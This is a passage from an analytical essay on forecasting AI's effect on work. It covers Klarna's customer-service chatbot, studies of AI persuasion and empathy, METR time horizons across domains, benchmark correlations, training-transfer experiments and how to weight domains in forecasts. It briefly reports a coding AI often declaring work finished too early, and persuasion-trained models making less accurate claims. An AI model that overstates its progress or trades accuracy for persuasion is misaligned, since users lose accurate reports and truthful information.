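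Three months later he said that Klarna had paid too much attention to cost and ended up with "lower quality". He said that customers would always be able to reach a person and that the company was hiring again. Many news reports described this as the project's collapse. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported it alongside an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the promised return.

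The rehiring was tiny. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that the pilot had two agents, who worked remotely and chose their own hours. Klarna hoped that people like them would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it employed through outside contractors. So the plan was mostly to exchange one group of people for another, and the chatbot kept its work. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, gives the company's figures from the following week:

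| Measure | Chatbot | Human agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of customer service chats | About two thirds | About one third |
| Average time to resolve a chat | 2 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Customer satisfaction | Same average score | Same average score |

The chatbot handled 1.3 million errands a month, which Siemiatkowski equated to the work of about 800 people. In November 2025, he put the figure at 853 agents and the savings at $60 million (CX Dive, 2025).

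Klarna's chatbot handled two thirds of chats but a smaller share of the work. If Klarna still had 2,000 to 3,000 outsourced agents, a chatbot doing the work of another 800 was handling only 21 to 29% of the total. Simple questions, such as whether a payment went through, are numerous but quick to answer. People still handled the long conversations, and some of those agents presumably answered phone calls.

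The equal satisfaction scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the chatbot and the human agents weren't answering the same questions. The software engineer and writer Gergely Orosz tested the chatbot in 2024 and found that it recited Klarna's documents accurately and quickly passed him on to a person. A chatbot that passes hard cases to people can get good scores because the questions it answers itself are easier.

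Even the comparison with full-time agents depends on how Klarna counts the bot's work. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* reports that the bot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, equivalent to the work of 700 people. That is nearly 3,300 conversations per agent, about twice the figure implied by 1.3 million errands and 800 people. Perhaps an errand can take several conversations, or the bot had since moved on to harder problems. For example, it had learned to explain why Klarna had turned a customer down for a service.

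Klarna's own staff shrank from 5,527 in 2022 to about 2,900 in 2025. Entrepreneur attributes this to a hiring freeze and to people leaving, with AI taking over their work. But these figures include marketing and other departments and exclude the outsourced agents, so they are a poor measure of how many customer service jobs the chatbot replaced.

Siemiatkowski misjudged both the chatbot, which wasn't good enough at complicated problems, and the agents' job, in which those problems took up most of the time. He told Kantrowitz that he belonged in the "Elon Musk box" of people who say three months when they mean three years. The case is barely relevant to domain proximity bias, however, because Siemiatkowski buys AI rather than building it, was talking about his own business, and had a company to take public.

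Other employers have moved slowly. Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, reports a survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner. Only 21% had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7%. If all the organisations were the same size, that would be about 3.5% of all agents. Gibson (2026), in *AI ROI falls short for customer service*, reports that just 4% of service organisations had achieved the return they expected from AI.

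These figures measure adoption, and an organisation can keep its human agents for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, such as customer demand. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers, in which 50% found service easier when companies used generative AI, while 87% considered the option of a human agent essential. Many of those people may rarely use the option, but a company that promises it still needs somebody to answer.

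### Persuasion and empathy

Both of these forecasts came true later than predicted or not at all, which seems to support Frey and Osborne's view that social intelligence would be one of the main barriers to automation. But AI acquired some social skills surprisingly early, at least in writing.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans debated assigned topics online with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher (uncertainty range 26% to 161%) than when the opponent was a person without them. Without the personal facts, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human.

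*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes AI persuasive in a much larger set of experiments, in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked with 19 language models about political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by as much as 27%. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

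Persuasion in a short online debate between strangers is fairly easy to measure. Researchers ask people for their opinion before and after the conversation, and a company can train a model on the difference. Machines can therefore learn some social skills from feedback that is easy to collect. A nurse who has to persuade a frightened patient to accept treatment has a harder task, and the result may take months to appear. Online debates are poor evidence about whether AI could do that work.

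*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 studies that compared the empathy of replies to patients. Raters judged the chatbots more empathic by 0.87 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated more empathic than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time. These studies have a similar limit, because almost all of them compared written text, and the raters were often not the patients who had asked the questions. Doctors at the end of a shift also lack the time to write the long, kind replies that a chatbot can.

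Who people think they are talking to matters too. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which more than 6,000 participants read AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, made a similar point to Quiroz-Gutierrez, saying that a computer can't hold a crying patient's hand.

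This makes forecasts about care hard to score. If AI writes the better message but people value it less because it comes from AI, training the AI to be more skilled wouldn't fix the shortfall. The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) excludes work in which being human is itself an advantage, but it is unclear how much of nursing or counselling that covers. Two forecasters could give very different dates only because they exclude different parts of this work.

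Many people accept company from a machine. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Common Sense Media (2025) surveyed 1,060 American teenagers about AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as a friend or a character, and found that 72% had tried one and 52% used one regularly. Adoption was fast here, whereas in radiology it lagged behind capability. A teenager can start talking to a chatbot without a licence, approval from an insurer or hospital committee, or proof that it works.

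Anyone who expected AI to master social skills of every kind last underestimated its capability, at least in text conversation. Economists and machine-learning researchers both misjudged the level AI would reach in this domain, but their mistake doesn't show that practitioners gave social work too little weight. The scarcity of social benchmarks may have contributed, because forecasters had few scores from which to see progress, though it could equally have hidden a lack of progress. If domain proximity bias works by leaving people ignorant of other fields, their errors about those fields needn't all be optimistic.

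### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. If the jobs disappeared at a constant yearly rate, about a fifth would have gone by now.

Job losses on that scale are not apparent in the job market as a whole. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI is poised to take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not whole jobs. Gartner's figures for customer service, where companies started early, are also far below the forecast. The forecast could still come true if most of the losses come late, as they would if AI had to become reliable at nearly all of a job before employers stopped hiring people for it.

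Herpfer expects most jobs to be reasonably safe in the medium run, and compares AI to the spreadsheet. People in the 1990s thought spreadsheets would replace accountants, but the software did the routine sums and the accountants moved into advice. The comparison works only as long as AI can't give that advice too. Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model can at least try to explain a tax rule to a client. Herpfer allows for this by excluding the case in which AI becomes AGI, which is what Amodei's critics and supporters mostly disagree about.

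Amodei's forecast is also hard to score because "could" doesn't give a probability, and a count of jobs in 2030 won't show how many there would have been without AI. He has since put more emphasis on AI transforming and expanding some kinds of work.

Siemiatkowski made a smaller prediction that is easier to check. In May 2025 he expected Klarna's workforce to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year, and said the decline would very likely speed up within 12 months as the technology improved. A steady decline would have brought the workforce to roughly 2,700 by the end of 2025. Klarna reported a 49% fall since late 2022, which implies about 2,800 employees, so it was slightly behind that pace with about four months to go.

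Both men were forecasting jobs, which depend on AI's capability, the make-up of the work, and adoption. Amodei's forecast is more relevant to domain proximity bias because he runs a company that builds AI and uses it heavily for programming. But even if half of entry-level office jobs still exist in 2030, we couldn't tell from that alone whether he relied too much on what he had seen in software, because employers might have kept people even if AI could do their work.

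## Does progress in software and mathematics predict progress elsewhere?

Anyone who uses experience with software to forecast AI progress in office work assumes that progress in one transfers to the other. METR had found that time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months, and perhaps every four months from 2024. In July 2025 it published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which examines whether time horizons grew at a similar rate on other kinds of task.

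### Time horizons outside software

METR ran almost no new tests. It chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many AI systems and some information about how long the tasks take people. It then fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve that it uses for software. If h is an AI's 50% horizon and t is the time a person needs for a task, the AI's odds of success are

e^(β · log₂(h/t))

Each doubling of a task's length therefore divides the odds of success by e^β. On METR's own tasks, β averages about 0.6, so a doubling divides the odds by about 1.8, and an AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about 23% of eight-hour tasks. METR also corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

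Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both h and β, so METR assumed β was 0.6 for those benchmarks. The assumption matters most when an AI does very well or very badly. An AI that completes 80% of a set of one-hour tasks has a horizon of about five hours if β is 0.6, but only 2.2 hours if β is 1.2. Some of the human times were also rough estimates. For a mathematics contest with 15 questions in three hours, METR assumed the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest.

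| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not estimated |

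The growth in software horizons was therefore not unusual. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, though the individual estimates are noisy.

The driving row is the only one that doesn't come from a benchmark, and its figure covers only Tesla. Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in 2025, so Tesla's rate of improvement may be a poor guide to driving in general.

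Time horizons don't suit every kind of task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Much longer videos were only moderately harder, so a "video horizon" would mean little. Care work may have the same problem, since a long conversation with a patient isn't necessarily harder than a short one.

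### A gap in level or a gap in rate

A horizon 50 times shorter sounds like a huge disadvantage, but it matters much less if both horizons are growing quickly. If a domain needs an R-fold gain to reach the level that software has now, and its horizon doubles every d months, the wait is

d · log₂R

| Gain needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 23 months | 9.4 years |
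| 100-fold | 2.2 years | 11 years |
| 1,200-fold, from two minutes to a 40-hour week | 3.4 years | 17 years |

METR put computer use about two years behind software, mathematics and science questions. If time horizons in both kinds of work keep doubling at the same rate, the lag stays at two years. If one domain's horizon doubles every 4 months and another's every 20, the ratio between them grows about fivefold each year, and the slower domain falls further behind.

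Shumer's forecast for law and medicine depends on a short, constant lag. METR's result for computer use supports a constant lag, though a longer one than Shumer's, and the result for Tesla doesn't support one. A forecaster predicting a new domain from software therefore needs to know how fast that domain is improving, which a single disappointing score can't show.

Based on these trends, METR suggested that even in domains where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes, horizons might grow to days or weeks within five years. That is easily possible if horizons double every four months, but not at Tesla's slower rate.

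METR hasn't published a newer comparison across domains. METR (2026) revised its software tasks in January and found that the long-run doubling time was still 196 days. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the software side of the comparison has become harder to measure as AI has improved.

Computer use has advanced. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop, up from 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. These are the AI's working times, so they aren't horizons, and METR used an earlier version of OSWorld. The scores alone don't show whether computer use is still two years behind.

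METR notes that the benchmarks in its comparison mostly omit the key skills of managers and nurses, which it calls the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Computer use was the only domain with short horizons, so the study can't show whether domains that start far behind usually catch up. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks for tasks that AI is about to master. If so, almost any collection of benchmarks will make progress look faster and more even than it is.

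### One number for many tests

A second kind of evidence comes from comparing many AI systems on many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. The model assigns each system a single capability number for all the tests, including those of code, images and general knowledge.

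The model's predictions had an average R² (roughly the share of the variation in scores that they account for) of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also used the capability number to predict METR's software horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the systems METR had tested and checked it on the rest, where R² was 0.85. Individual benchmarks had a median R² of 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, did worse than guessing the average horizon for every system. In this small sample, a mixture of tests predicted software ability better than a well-known software test.

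It is tempting to conclude that all these tests measure the same underlying ability. But newer systems are better at nearly everything, and two skills that both improve over time will be correlated even if developers have to work on each one separately. Suppose each skill improves by g points a year over T years, and individual systems differ from the trend by independent amounts with a standard deviation of s. If releases are spread evenly over the period, the correlation between the two skills is

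g²T² / (g²T² + 12s²)

If average scores on two skills each rise 10 points a year, and individual systems vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation between the skills is 0.92 among systems released over six years but only 0.25 among systems released in a single year. In both cases, the scores are correlated only because companies kept improving both skills.

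Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that scores tend to correlate more strongly when the systems tested span a wide range of release dates. METR's time horizons, for example, include systems from 2019 to 2025, and the oldest of these would score lowest on almost any test. A fairer test of transfer would compare systems released at about the same time and built with similar computing power.

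### Deep or contingent ability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but forecasts should differ, because progress in code should carry over to accounting in the deep world, while in the contingent world models get better at accounting only when somebody works on it.

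The analysis used principal components, which are weighted combinations of scores chosen to explain as much of the variation as possible. The first combination gave positive weights to all the main tests and explained about half the variation. The second separated systems that were good at computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics from systems with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models dominated one end of this second combination, which is why it was called "Claudiness". The remaining combinations each explained about as much variation as one would expect from noise.

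Even "about half" might be too high. Many systems had never been run on many of the tests, so Epoch filled in the missing scores using the results of similar systems. This is reasonable, but it probably makes systems look more consistent across tests than they are.

The second factor is modest evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding, and its models became excellent at coding without becoming equally good at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern over most generations of Claude. The gap had shrunk by May 2026, when the mathematics index for the two latest Opus models was within one point of their general index.

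Researchers disagree on how many factors explain AI models' test results. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. The number found depends partly on which tests are chosen, and the blog argues that such studies need to cover most of the relevant abilities before their results mean much.

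### What a common factor says about untested work

Suppose an AI's level in some untested domain is

λC + u

where C is its general capability, λ is how strongly the domain depends on that capability, and u is everything else. The 38 benchmarks can provide a good estimate of C. But they can't provide λ for nursing, because estimating it requires scores in nursing. If λ is large, nursing will improve along with everything else. If λ is near zero, C could double without much effect on patients.

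When developers introduce benchmarks on new subjects, the existing index of the common factor usually predicts the results quite well. This is good reason to expect the index to predict performance on the next written exam or office task. It is much weaker evidence about physical tasks such as lifting a patient, because all 38 benchmarks consist of tasks that an AI can attempt on a computer.

The choice of tests also affects C. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight. A "general" capability number can therefore give extra weight to familiar domains even though nobody chose the weights.

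Epoch AI suggests testing the deep explanation with an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for. But outsiders don't know what companies have trained their models on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. Tests that the best models fail also attract more attention than tests on which they do as well as expected, which could make transfer look weaker than it is.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

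Experiments avoid some of these problems. Researchers can train one model on a single subject and see whether its scores on other subjects change. Any change must come from that training, not from a newer design or a larger budget.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a medium-sized model only on mathematics, either by having it copy worked solutions from a larger model or by using reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching correct answers in its own way. Both methods greatly improved its mathematics. On tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, its average score rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.1% with copying. The method used to train a model for mathematics can therefore determine whether its other skills improve or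 get worse.

Reinforcement learning also raised the model's score on programming problems from 29.7% to 40.6%. Its score on medical questions rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%. Its score on planning problems rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, but copying raised it even more. Much of that gain may have come from learning to answer such questions in the expected form.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) show the contrast between subjects more clearly. They trained a small model either on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, or on 5,000 open-ended chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies. Training on mathematics raised the model's score on a set of short programming problems from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training set contained almost no programming.

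One can measure transfer by dividing the gain from training on another subject by the gain from training on the subject itself:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After | After training on the tested subject | Share of the direct gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Competition mathematics | 71.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 93% |
| Mathematics | Hard chat requests | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |
| Mathematics | General chat requests | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |

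Training on chat worked nearly as well for mathematics as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics was a much poorer substitute for training on chat. Using more questions with checkable answers didn't help either. Another model, trained on 46 times as many, scored only 30.3 on the general chat requests. These results fit poorly with the idea that AI will master checkable subjects first and then carry the skill over to everything else.

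The chat results have a weakness because the language model that judged them may have favored similar replies to the model that scored replies during training. Yin and colleagues found that the gap remained after they allowed for length and formatting, so those factors alone don't explain it, but this doesn't show that people would prefer the replies as strongly.

Other experiments found less transfer. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on six subjects separately. The models got better at mathematics, code and science when trained on other subjects, but they improved at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables mainly when trained on those tasks. The researchers suspect that the models' earlier training included so much mathematics, code and science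 that almost any further training could bring that knowledge out.

If this is right, software and mathematics benefit more from transfer than most fields do, and a forecaster who studies only those two will overestimate how well transfer works in general. Law might benefit similarly, because so much legal writing exists. Skills that people rarely write down would benefit less.

Training on mathematics can also make a model worse at other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with harder ones, the model got better at mathematics but scored 9.2 points lower on the short programming problems. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with other mathematics tests but had limited effects elsewhere, and that the largest models got worse at a type of logic puzzle.

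### Transfer between kinds of work

Newer experiments use longer tasks that look more like jobs. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard set of software problems, still rose by 5.8 percentage points.

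The proposed explanation for the gain is that both kinds of work need the same habits, such as keeping the overall goal in mind, gathering the relevant facts and checking the result. After the office training, the share of attempts in which the model ran formal tests on its code nearly doubled. The explanation is plausible, and it would apply in the other direction too, so software training that teaches a model to check its work should also help it reconcile accounts.

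The evidence is still limited. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data and benefits if customers believe that its tasks improve many skills. A companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), acknowledges that the team completed only one full training run at this scale and couldn't calculate proper margins of error.

The same company has also tested training on code. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a model on 1,700 programming tasks, which raised its scores on six other programming benchmarks by between 4.7 and 20 points. The largest gain was on long projects that people might need hundreds of hours to finish, but it was an increase from one project in 20 to five in 20. The model seems to have learned to finish jobs properly, since its typical failed attempt on one benchmark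 before training already passed 86% of the checks for the requested feature. But all six benchmarks test programming, so the experiment can't show whether the habit carries over to office work.

Whether progress carries over to another task may depend more on the task's structure than on its subject. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a model trained on customer support in a simulated company. The model improved most broadly on other tasks that involved finding data in several steps, satisfying constraints and producing structured output. It remained weak at monitoring computer systems and using one popular note-taking program.

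In these experiments, office training improved programming and mathematics training improved chat, so abilities are unlikely to be entirely separate. But the subject of the training mattered too much for a single ability to plausibly govern everything. Forecasters can therefore expect better coding models to be somewhat better at written office work, but not as good as they would be if companies also trained them on that work. None of the experiments involved a robot or a meeting with another person, so they provide almost no evidence about nursing care or construction.

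### Benchmarks compared with paid work

AI could also improve on benchmarks in many domains without becoming equally useful for the work those benchmarks represent. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and are easy to score, which is often not true of ordinary work. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic checks.

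Tests built from paid work more closely resemble what people do in their jobs. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks written by professionals, the best models had matched human experts by the end of 2025. The tasks come from many occupations, so this is strong evidence that progress reached well beyond software.

However, a model can match an expert on a single GDPval task and still fall short of what an employer expects from someone who knows the organisation and its past projects. METR's software tasks have the same limit. METR compares its horizons to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do, because people who already know a project would probably finish the same work faster. This gap between doing isolated tasks and working with knowledge of a project exists within software too, so a forecaster could overlook it without giving any domain the wrong weight.

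### Easy and hard tasks within software

The difference between tidy and ordinary tasks can be as large as the difference between domains. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated in March 2026 that the 50% horizon for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was between a month and several years of human work. That was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas the researcher had expected about four times.

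AI's time horizon was two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. If both estimates are right, its horizon was 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked software than on the ordinary work of people who build AI. METR had found a similar gap between software and computer use.

When work is easy to verify, companies can train an AI on more examples of it, and the AI can check its own work during the task. When programming, it can write tests, run its program, fix whatever fails and repeat, so it can make many mistakes and still finish. The author thinks the second advantage is the larger one. Tasks that a company can score during training, but that the AI can't easily check for itself, seem to be much more like hard-to-check tasks than easy-to-check ones.

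Paying lawyers to grade an AI's contracts, for example, helps with training but doesn't give the AI a way to check a new contract while writing it. Such training might therefore close only the smaller part of the gap.

The author tried the method on two large software projects and estimates that the AI did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them with only an hour or two of initial guidance and some later reminders. The code was poor, and the AI often treated the work as finished too early. It did much worse on a research task where progress depended on choosing good ideas. The author thinks that this kind of judgment is improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks, and that it doesn't transfer well between domains.

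These are one person's estimates, and the post doesn't identify the two projects. But the author had badly underestimated coding models on one kind of software despite working with them every day, much as expert panels underestimated models in mathematics.

The author also raised a more general forecast, the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, largely because of progress on easily checked software. The author concedes that not much AI research is easy to check, so the change could reflect domain proximity bias. But software is highly relevant to AI research, and the author gives several other reasons, including faster progress in general and a planned increase in computing power. Using the same evidence to predict earlier automation of nursing would need a separate argument.

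### Deciding what to build and answering for it

Even an AI that had completely mastered coding might not automate software engineering. In AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the job as a sandwich with three layers. Engineers first decide what to build, then design and write the code, and finally deliver a product they have tested and can answer for. AI has shrunk the middle layer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better capabilities alone won't remove the other two, and that the same holds for most knowledge work.

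Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AI agents increased the number of lines written eightfold, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%. If coding takes a share s of the total time and AI makes it k times faster, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With k at 8, a 30% rise implies that coding had taken about 26% of the time. That is within the range of 9% to 61% from earlier studies that Narayanan and Kapoor quote. If AI made coding instant, output would be only 36% higher than without AI. Lines of code are a crude measure of speed, since AI may write more lines than necessary, but the calculation shows how little may be left to gain from faster coding.

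The argument is much weaker as a claim about what AI will be able to do. Deciding what to build means weighing users' needs, the market and regulations, and the essay doesn't show that AI can't learn to do this. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will delegate more decisions as AI improves. They expect people to focus on harder decisions instead, but that is a prediction about the division of labour, and it would fail if AI became better at those too.

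They also say that companies can't ship important code without human checks because current AI is too unreliable. That unreliability is a limit on capability, and it could shrink. In the Redwood experiments, AI already did part of the delivery layer by writing tests and repairing what failed, at least where good tests were easy to write. But the weak judgment that the Redwood author describes is what one would expect if the outer layers were harder to automate than the middle one.

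A company might want a named person to be accountable for its software even if AI tested it better than any engineer could. Narayanan and Kapoor want laws and professional norms to preserve that role. Such rules would slow adoption, but a capability forecast could still be right. Judges could compare how well AI and engineers choose features and approve releases, without knowing who made each decision. This would help to separate limits on AI's capability from demands for accountability. If AI did as well as the engineers and companies still kept people in charge, accountability would be the obstacle to adoption. Worse decisions by AI would mean that its skill at writing code had been a poor guide to the rest of the job, even within software.

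## How can a forecast allow for domains that are poorly measured?

Suppose AI reaches the human level in software in 2027, mathematics in 2028, office work in 2031 and physical work in 2038. A forecaster who leans on familiar domains and weights the four at 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% would conclude that AI can do half of all work in 2027. With weights that follow the labour market (5%, 3%, 52% and 40%), AI can do only 8% of all work in 2028 and 60% in 2031.

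| AI matches people in | Forecaster's weights | Labour-market weights |
|---|---|---|
| At least one kind of work | 2027 | 2027 |
| Half of all work | 2027 | 2031 |
| All work | 2038 | 2038 |

Correcting the weights changes only the middle row, so before correcting them a forecaster has to decide whether the outcome depends on the average domain, the last one or the first one. A modest disagreement about how to count jobs could also move the halfway date by seven years. If physical work had 51% of the weight instead of 40%, the date would be 2038.

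### When the last domain holds everything back

By definition, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is not reached until AI masters the last domain. Economic growth can also depend on that domain, because different kinds of work depend on each other. A hospital that could do its paperwork instantly would still need someone to lift patients. Economists call such domains bottlenecks or weak links. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the name of the well-known O-ring model to the faulty gasket involved in the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger.

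In the strictest case, everything the economy produces needs all four kinds of work in fixed proportions. If the weights are shares of working time, the formula for programmers' output then applies to the whole economy. AI that did all non-physical work instantly in 2031 would multiply output by at most 1/0.4, or 2.5. The forecaster who gives physical work a weight of 5% would expect output to multiply by up to 1/0.05, or 20.

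Real economies are more flexible, because people can buy more of whatever becomes cheap. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, represents this flexibility with a single fixed number, which its developers acknowledge is "quite simplified". Economists also disagree about how much bottlenecks limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which slowly improving human labour holds growth back, and another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

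A domain's share of jobs doesn't show whether it is a bottleneck. Under the economist Restrepo's definition, described in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows without limit. A task that occupies 1% of workers could meet this definition. If the main constraint is the cost of having people check AI's work, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, law could hold back growth as much as physical work such as construction.

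### When one domain is enough

Other outcomes require only one capability. Someone forecasting when AI will automate AI research, or forecasting AI-enabled cyberattacks, can reasonably give nursing no weight.

Poorly measured domains matter when any single domain could cause the outcome. Suppose cybersecurity, biology and persuasion each have an independent 10% chance of leading to a disaster. The total chance is 27%, but a forecaster who watches only the domain with good benchmarks would estimate 10%. Weighting the domains by employment would make no sense here, because any one of them is enough to cause the disaster.

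### Forecasting each domain before combining

When an outcome depends on many kinds of work, the simplest correction is to write down a forecast for each domain before combining them. This at least forces forecasters to notice which domains they have no evidence for.

Breaking work into steps can change the estimates considerably. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to estimate how much time chatbots could save on tasks in O\*NET. In one, a language model rated each task with a general scoring guide. In the other, a language model played a worker, listed the steps of the task and estimated the saving at each step. The scoring guide implied that AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 68.7% of occupations, compared with 46.6% under the step-by-step method.

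For taking restaurant reservations, the scoring guide gave an estimated saving of 80–100% and the step-by-step method gave 0–25%, partly because a chatbot is little help with a waiting list unless it can send the messages itself. Wan and colleagues think the lower estimates are more realistic. But language models produced both sets, and nobody timed real workers, so the comparison shows that detail lowers the estimates but doesn't show whether it makes them more accurate.

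Combining domain forecasts can introduce a new error if the forecaster wrongly assumes that the domains are independent. If each of four domains has an 80% chance of reaching the human level by 2040, the chance that all four do is 41% if they are independent and 80% if they always succeed or fail together. With 23 job families at 95% each, the chances are 31% and 95%. A forecaster who assumes independence can therefore make full automation look more distant just by dividing work into more domains. The experiments on transfer suggest that written tasks, at least, are far from independent. The expected share of work that AI can do avoids this error because it is the same weighted sum whether or not the domains are independent.

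### Weights from jobs, wages or output

The choice of weights depends on what the forecast is for. Weighting by employment counts a cleaner and a surgeon equally, while weighting by total pay gives the surgeon more influence. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) combines each sector's share of GDP with each occupation's share of employment in the sector. It leaves wages out of the weights because it already values each task at the worker's hourly wage, and counting pay twice would favour well-paid occupations.

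Krishnan and colleagues reweighted their test of occupational knowledge by each occupation's total pay. The top three AI systems stayed in the same order and their scores rose by 4 to 5 points, so economic weights don't always make AI look worse. The effect was probably small because the researchers had already divided the questions among job groups roughly by pay. Scores varied much more between job groups. The leading systems scored 78–80% on questions for healthcare practitioners and 36–43% on questions for office support staff, so an average would be a poor guide to either group.

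Any such weights describe today's economy. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scored occupations by how much of their work is carrying out tasks rather than evaluating them. The scores based on O\*NET data from November 2021 and May 2026 had a correlation of 0.996. Jobs may have changed very little in that time, or O\*NET may be slow to revise its descriptions.

The economic value of each kind of work could change much faster. Suppose AI cuts the cost of software work by 90%. If people want no more software than before, software's share of spending on work falls from 5% to about 0.5%. If they want ten times as much, the share stays at 5%. Anyone who uses today's weights in a forecast for 2038 implicitly assumes that demand will grow enough to offset the lower cost.

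With the correct weights, a missing score also makes the total more uncertain. At the levels in the original example, software, mathematics and office work contribute 27.5 points to the labour-market average. If the level in physical work could be anywhere from 0 to 50, the total could be anywhere from 27.5 to 47.5, compared with 73 to 75.5 under the forecaster's own weights. Giving too much weight to well-measured domains therefore makes this forecast much too high and makes it look eight times as precise as it should.

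### Taking test questions from a list of jobs

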